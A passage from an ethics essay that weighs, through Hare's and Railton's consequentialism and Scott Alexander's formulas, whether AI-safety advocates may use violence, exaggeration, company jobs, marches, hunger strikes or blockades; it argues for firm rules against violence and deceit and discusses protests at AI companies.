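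An act-consequentialist can accept the second reason only if one person's refusal affects what others do. Refusing to tell a lie that would have stayed secret might not affect anyone else's behavior. But an assassination is public, and others considering violence will hear of it, so an assassin can hardly avoid weakening the norm he breaks.

Hare's account therefore supports holding the rule against violence about as firmly as any rule can be held. Like the doctor who might kill a friendless man for his organs, a would-be attacker could almost never know enough to justify breaking it. A movement also has to choose rules that suit everyone who might hear them, including people in a crisis. If the lawyer in the Altman case is right about her client's psychosis, perhaps no rule would have made a difference to him. But a movement that opposed violence only because it doesn't work would invite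 each listener to judge whether it might work this time. On Railton's account, an aversion to killing is also part of a decent character, and a person who could calmly set it aside for a good cause would probably be dangerous in the rest of her life too.

Neither Hare's account nor Railton's goes as far as Mowshowitz, who says violence would be immoral even if it were effective. If "effective" means only that an attack delayed a company's work, Hare and Railton could agree with him, because the attack might do more harm than the delay did good. But if an attack had the best results overall, counting every effect on law, trust and other people's behaviour, it would be the right act by both their criteria, even if a good person would never commit it. Hooker's rule-consequentialism helps less here than usual, because it allows an exception for preventing disasters, and human extinction is the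 clearest possible case for that exception.

An act-consequentialist who wants to be honest with her critics should admit that she can imagine a case in which killing someone would be for the best. She can add that she doesn't expect ever to be in one, and that she wouldn't trust her own judgment if she thought she was. This is less reassuring than "never", but it doesn't mean she is secretly willing to kill. Many of her critics would presumably say the same about killing a dictator on the eve of a genocide.

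### Exaggeration and deceit

The best-known case of dishonesty in AI-risk circles is that of Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded, collapsed in November 2022. He had been one of the largest donors to AI-risk work and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, responded that clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose the reasoning that the ends justify the means.

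Advocates face smaller temptations more often. A campaigner who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% might say 50% on television, because more viewers would write to their representatives. An AI company's lobbyist might tell officials that a foreign rival is six months behind when he believes the gap is two years, because he thinks the world will be safer if his company wins. Both expect a small exaggeration to do a great deal of good, and both work among colleagues who would like them to be right. The arguments from error and trust apply to them as they do to the researcher.

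A rule against deceit doesn't require scientific precision in every statement. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), protesters chalked "Extinction is on the table" on a San Francisco pavement during a march in September 2026. Passers-by don't expect a slogan to be precise, but they take a probability or a test result literally, so a campaigner has to be exact when giving one.

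The harder cases involve choosing which concerns to talk about. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing worry among people focused on extinction that campaigning on ordinary concerns, such as job losses and cyberattacks, would push extinction out of legislation, but suggests that these concerns may instead get it onto the agenda. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction can honestly talk about jobs if she thinks AI threatens them and doesn't hide what worries her most. She would be deceiving people if she warned them about data centres' water use while thinking it trivial.

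Honesty also doesn't require her to say everything she believes. Mowshowitz asks people not to call AI developers murderers or say that they brought an attack on themselves, even if the speaker thinks it is accurate. Someone who follows this advice withholds an opinion to avoid encouraging violence, and she misleads nobody as long as she doesn't deny holding it when asked.

Hare's account supports a firm rule of honesty, with exceptions for obvious emergencies, such as a threat to someone in hiding. Railton's supports it for people who have made honesty part of their character. Professional advocates have reason to be stricter than most people, because they make claims that their listeners can rarely check.

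### Scott Alexander's formulas

The rules on violence and honesty cover wrongs a person commits herself, while those on company jobs and protest cover helping or joining something that people she doesn't control may use for bad ends. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander describes how these rules divide the AI-safety movement. Some members want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Others want governments to pause or ban the research. Each side worries that the other is breaking a deontological bar.

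Those who want a pause ask how anyone could support a company whose product has an 80% chance of ending the world merely because a rival's has a 90% chance. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll on whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job might make the camp slightly less cruel, but it still seems wrong.

People who work with the companies worry about mass politics. To win national elections, campaigners would need short videos, simple chants, and allies as different as Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and people who just don't want a data centre near their homes. Organisers have limited control over who joins them, and Alexander observes that even movements founded on nonviolence work hard to keep violent people out.

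To judge these worries, he looks for a general account of what makes something a bar. He starts with a Kantian formula, "act as if your maxim would become a general law". This rules out assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army. Wars would end if every country did this, but it would be a disaster for Ukraine to do it alone.

Alexander's next formula is "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm". This allows Ukraine to keep its army, because other countries have kept theirs. It still rules out assassination, because assassination is rare and governments punish it. He admits that people eager to break a norm will always find some sign that it has stopped functioning. For example, several people have tried to kill Donald Trump. Alexander doesn't think this entitles anyone to retaliate, but he is sure somebody will think it does.

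A much milder case defeats this formula. Suppose he exaggerated an excellent charity's merits on his blog to get readers to give it more money. The internet clearly has no functioning norm against this, yet he thinks he shouldn't do it.

His last formula forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless other people are already breaking the norm and you would lose to them by keeping it. If Ukraine gave up its army, for example, it would lose to an enemy that kept its own. Other bloggers who exaggerate aren't doing it against him, and he can keep blogging without exaggerating too. But he isn't sure that exaggerating would ever become permissible, however badly he was losing to them.

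Hare's work suggests a simpler way to handle these cases. "Abolish your army" and "Abolish your army if your neighbours abolish theirs" are equally universal, so a country can universalize the second and keep its army for now. The blogger could likewise try to universalize "Exaggerate if the charity is excellent". The two conditional principles differ in what would happen if people accepted them in the world as it is. Countries can usually tell whether a hostile neighbour has an army, but bloggers are bad at telling whether their favourite charity is excellent enough to lie for. This test doesn't settle every case, but it explains Alexander's intuitions about both armies and blogs without relying on who defected first.

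Alexander concludes that neither side of the AI dispute is currently violating a norm. There are now many AI companies, with tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so any norm against supporting them has already collapsed. A norm against mass politics hardly exists. He isn't entirely comfortable with either verdict. The reasoning behind the first would also excuse the slightly less brutal guard. The second would allow a pause movement to become as unscrupulous as the worst movements, so he suggests that it should perhaps behave no worse than average, or no worse than its direct opponents.

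His verdict on the companies depends on his second formula, which he had already given up because of the blogger. The last formula demands more, because someone who works for an AI company would have to show that refusing the job would be like disarming alone. Many would say it is, because the most careless company will win if careful people stay away. They may be right, but that is a forecast about the AI industry that the people who want a pause don't share.

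### Working for an AI company

At the September march, protesters called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, said that no AI company had a right to be "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives", as quoted in Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. He objects to companies imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Almost anyone can see the force of that objection, but an act-consequentialist also has to ask whether one more employee makes the risk larger or smaller.

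People who take jobs at AI companies for the sake of safety expect to reduce the risk from AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls their strategy an "inside game", in which they do safety research at the leading companies or try to influence policy from government and think tanks.

Whether a safety researcher should take a company job depends heavily on the forecast of its effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that her work would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points by making the company's systems more reliable. It would also help the company sell its products and give its rivals a reason to hurry. She should decline the job if these side effects raised the chance by 0.2 points, but take it if they raised it by only 0.05. Because nobody can measure either effect, two consequentialists with the same values could adopt opposite rules, and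 each would regard the other's as harmful.

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Scott Alexander, argues that a deontological bar can apply only to people with certain beliefs. Nobody would object to working for an AI company that helped puppies. People object because a company may cause something like human extinction, so someone who supports it breaks a bar only if they believe this is reasonably likely. Similarly, activists break a bar only if they intend their campaign to be dishonest or extreme, or perhaps if they expect it to lead to violence. They needn't believe that their actions are forbidden. The writer thinks that without this condition the supposed bars are only "consequentialism in disguise". On this view, a critic who really objects to somebody's forecast should say so instead of accusing them of breaking a rule.

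One commenter replied that a rule is supposed to constrain people with many different beliefs, including those who believe it gives the wrong answer in the present case. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" is strong because it is short, and that a rule full of conditions about intent no longer works as a prohibition. The writer answered that people already read intent into that commandment. They take it to forbid murder but not driving, though drivers sometimes kill people.

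The reply is right about blame, because a person who sincerely thinks her company is safe isn't doing the same thing as one who expects it to cause a disaster and doesn't care. The condition also fits honesty, since a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

The rule works less well for choosing a job. It would apply to a safety researcher who thinks her company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if she took the job to reduce that chance, but not to an engineer who has never thought about the risk. If everyone followed it, the companies would lose their most worried employees. It would also give people with well-paid jobs another reason to believe that their employers are safe, and Hare thought people distort beliefs of this sort to suit themselves. A firm rule needs to depend on something harder to adjust than a person's own estimate of the risk.

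William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, offers an alternative. He worked at OpenAI for three years on preparing for AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly most of what a human can.) He imagines that in the 1940s he might have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first. He hopes that he would then have resigned, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Germany wouldn't succeed. He doesn't think people can rely on choosing whatever seems to have the best consequences, because their picture of the world may be wrong and their thinking corrupt. He describes his approach as closer to rule-consequentialism than to act-consequentialism, and he proposes eight principles:

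- Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority you can for risky decisions.
- Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
- If you are racing, have an exit strategy.
- Keep accurate information about the race at all times.
- Compare the harm of your opponent winning with the risks of racing.
- Seriously try the alternatives to racing.
- Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
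- Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

Saunders defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people because you think the world will be better off if you win. Anyone who helps a company because it is the least irresponsible one is racing by this definition. He doesn't forbid it, but he asks such people to write down when they would stop, for instance once their lead was so large that they no longer needed to hurry. He thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough to justify a risky decision. Benefits ten times as large might be enough if independent reviewers had checked the case and the estimates weren't themselves off by a factor of ten.

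Saunders began to think about these principles when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, which grades how dangerous its systems are. The first draft didn't specify whether the company would release a system it had placed in the most dangerous category. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Anyone can imagine such a situation, just as anyone can imagine a justified lie, but that is a poor reason to let a company decide for itself when it is in one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such systems unless it first reduced the risk, and he credits OpenAI for doing so.

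He later resigned because he had lost trust in the company's leaders. OpenAI gave departing employees agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, and it had kept these terms secret from current staff. It has since taken steps to withdraw them. His last principle had prepared him to resign. He suggests that leaving is the safest default when people don't know what to do and see that those in charge are withholding information from them or ignoring alternatives.

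Neither Hare's account nor Railton's supports a firm rule against ever working for an AI company, because the results of accepting such a rule are so uncertain. But both support firm conditions for staying. An employee's salary, shares and friendships give her motives to believe that her work is doing good, and her judgment may get worse the longer she stays. Saunders says that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. Yet some of his wording is loose, and an employee who wants to stay can nearly always say that her company sought as much outside authority as it could "under the circumstances". She would protect herself better by naming in advance the facts she will check, such as whether outsiders review risky releases and whether the chief executive can overrule them.

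### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades

PauseAI doesn't allow its members to use civil resistance or direct action, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). Reichstadter met another activist, Sam Kirchner, through PauseAI, and they shared an interest in these methods. Reichstadter later helped found Stop AI.

In September 2025 he sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and took only water, vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reported that Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began similar strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Neither company responded to the strikes.

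Trazzi then helped to organise a series of lawful marches under the name Stop the AI Race. Nearly 200 people took part in March 2026 and about 400 in July. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes the group's demand that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. A company could accept this demand without conceding the race, because it would have to pause only if its rivals did too. The same report says Trazzi led the July crowd in chanting expletives against Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such chants make people inside the companies wary of mass politics.

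The protests became more confrontational on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* describes a rally and a sit-in. The speakers at the rally included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given up a well-paid job at OpenAI because of his fears about AI. Members of Stop AI then sat down in front of Anthropic's doors, and police arrested and cited four of them. Within days, 22-year-old Elliot Callender started a new hunger strike outside the building, and by 2 December he was on his tenth day. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that he wants the company to lobby for a treaty between two countries, warn its users directly and stop using AI to improve AI. He thought it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go without food for 40 days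 or more.

A consequentialist has no good reason for a firm rule against lawful protest. Organisers can't control everyone who joins, just as a safety researcher can't control what her company does with her work. Both have to watch what they are contributing to and be ready to withdraw. PauseAI's experience suggests how difficult this is, since the suspect in the Altman case had posted on its online forum without ever explicitly calling for violence.

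Blockades break the law, and most people have good reason to treat obeying the law as a prima facie principle. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that researchers and campaigners keep giving warnings that are met with indifference, so campaigners move on to direct action. It lists sit-ins, blockades and politically motivated hacking among the usual forms. People who sit in front of a door act openly, accept arrest and do little lasting damage, so their act passes most of the tests for a justified override. Hacking is usually secret, and the hacker may not know what he will break. Saunders says he wouldn't condone sabotage of AI projects today, or at any time by anyone except a government.

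Someone who defends a blockade also has to accept it as a general practice. If campaigners may block Anthropic's doors for an afternoon because they think the stakes are high enough, then people who believe AI-safety groups are holding back cures for diseases may block doors too. Many societies tolerate a good deal of such protest, provided the protesters accept their punishment. PauseAI can still reasonably forbid blockades. Thousands of volunteers can follow a simple ban more easily than a set of tests for when a blockade is justified, and a ban may help the group keep the trust of legislators who would never meet with people who block doors. A different rule may suit Stop AI, which does different work.

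Hunger strikes are lawful, and their direct harm falls mostly on the striker. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, one commenter argued that the 2025 strike would reach only people who already agreed with it and might encourage others to harm themselves for attention. Another was undecided about hunger strikes but thought effective altruists were much too quick to dismiss them.

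Since the evidence is so thin, a hunger striker should be wary of his own estimate. The unilateralist's curse applies to him, since anyone can start a strike alone, and admiration from friends may make it harder to stop. If he is wrong, he loses little by striking for a week, but if he risks death he may not survive the mistake. He would be wise to set a limit beforehand and let a doctor enforce it. Trazzi seems to have been right to stop when he did.

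In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) describes a gap between AI-safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. This observation is a milder form of the charge that people who believed in the danger would turn to violence. Firm rules explain part of the gap, but people can also use a rule as an excuse for doing nothing. A better test of advocates' sincerity is whether they make the sacrifices their rules allow, as Kokotajlo did when he gave up his job.

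### Shared norms and contested forecasts

| Rule | What it rests on | What could justify an exception | Firmness that Hare's and Railton's accounts support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violence | A norm that most people share, and the near-certainty of error | Knowledge that hardly anyone could have | Close to exceptionless |
| No deceit | A norm that most people share but often break, and the need for trust | An emergency in plain view | Firm, especially for professional advocates |
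| No work for frontier AI companies | A forecast that helping any of them makes a catastrophe more likely | Good evidence that careful employees make it less likely | Firm conditions for staying, but no general ban |
| No mass politics or law-breaking protest | A forecast that crowds and arrests will discredit the cause or attract violence, and for blockades a shared norm of obeying the law | An open, nonviolent act whose damage is easy to repair | A presumption against breaking the law, but none against lawful protest |

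People can accept the first two rules whatever they think about AI. An executive who considers extinction a fantasy and a protester who expects it within ten years have much the same reasons not to attack or deceive each other, so each can rely on the other's restraint without first agreeing about the technology. That shared restraint isn't guaranteed to last. Mowshowitz cites polls in which large parts of the public no longer clearly oppose political violence, and he found people on Instagram cheering the attack on Altman's home for reasons unrelated to extinction. A person who refrains from violence only while the norm is functioning would have to keep checking whether it still was, but distrust of one's own judgment about violence is a reason to refrain whatever the polls show.

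The rules about company jobs and mass politics depend much more on forecasts. A ban on working for AI companies does harm if careful employees make those companies safer, and a ban on marching does harm if only public pressure will slow the companies down. Calling these rules deontological bars makes a disagreement about facts sound like an accusation of wrongdoing.

A forecast can still justify a fairly firm personal rule. An engineer who thought carefully last year and decided never to work for OpenAI shouldn't reconsider because it has offered to double her salary, but she should if she learns something new about what safety teams achieve there. She has little reason, though, to judge a friend who took the job as she would if he had lied.
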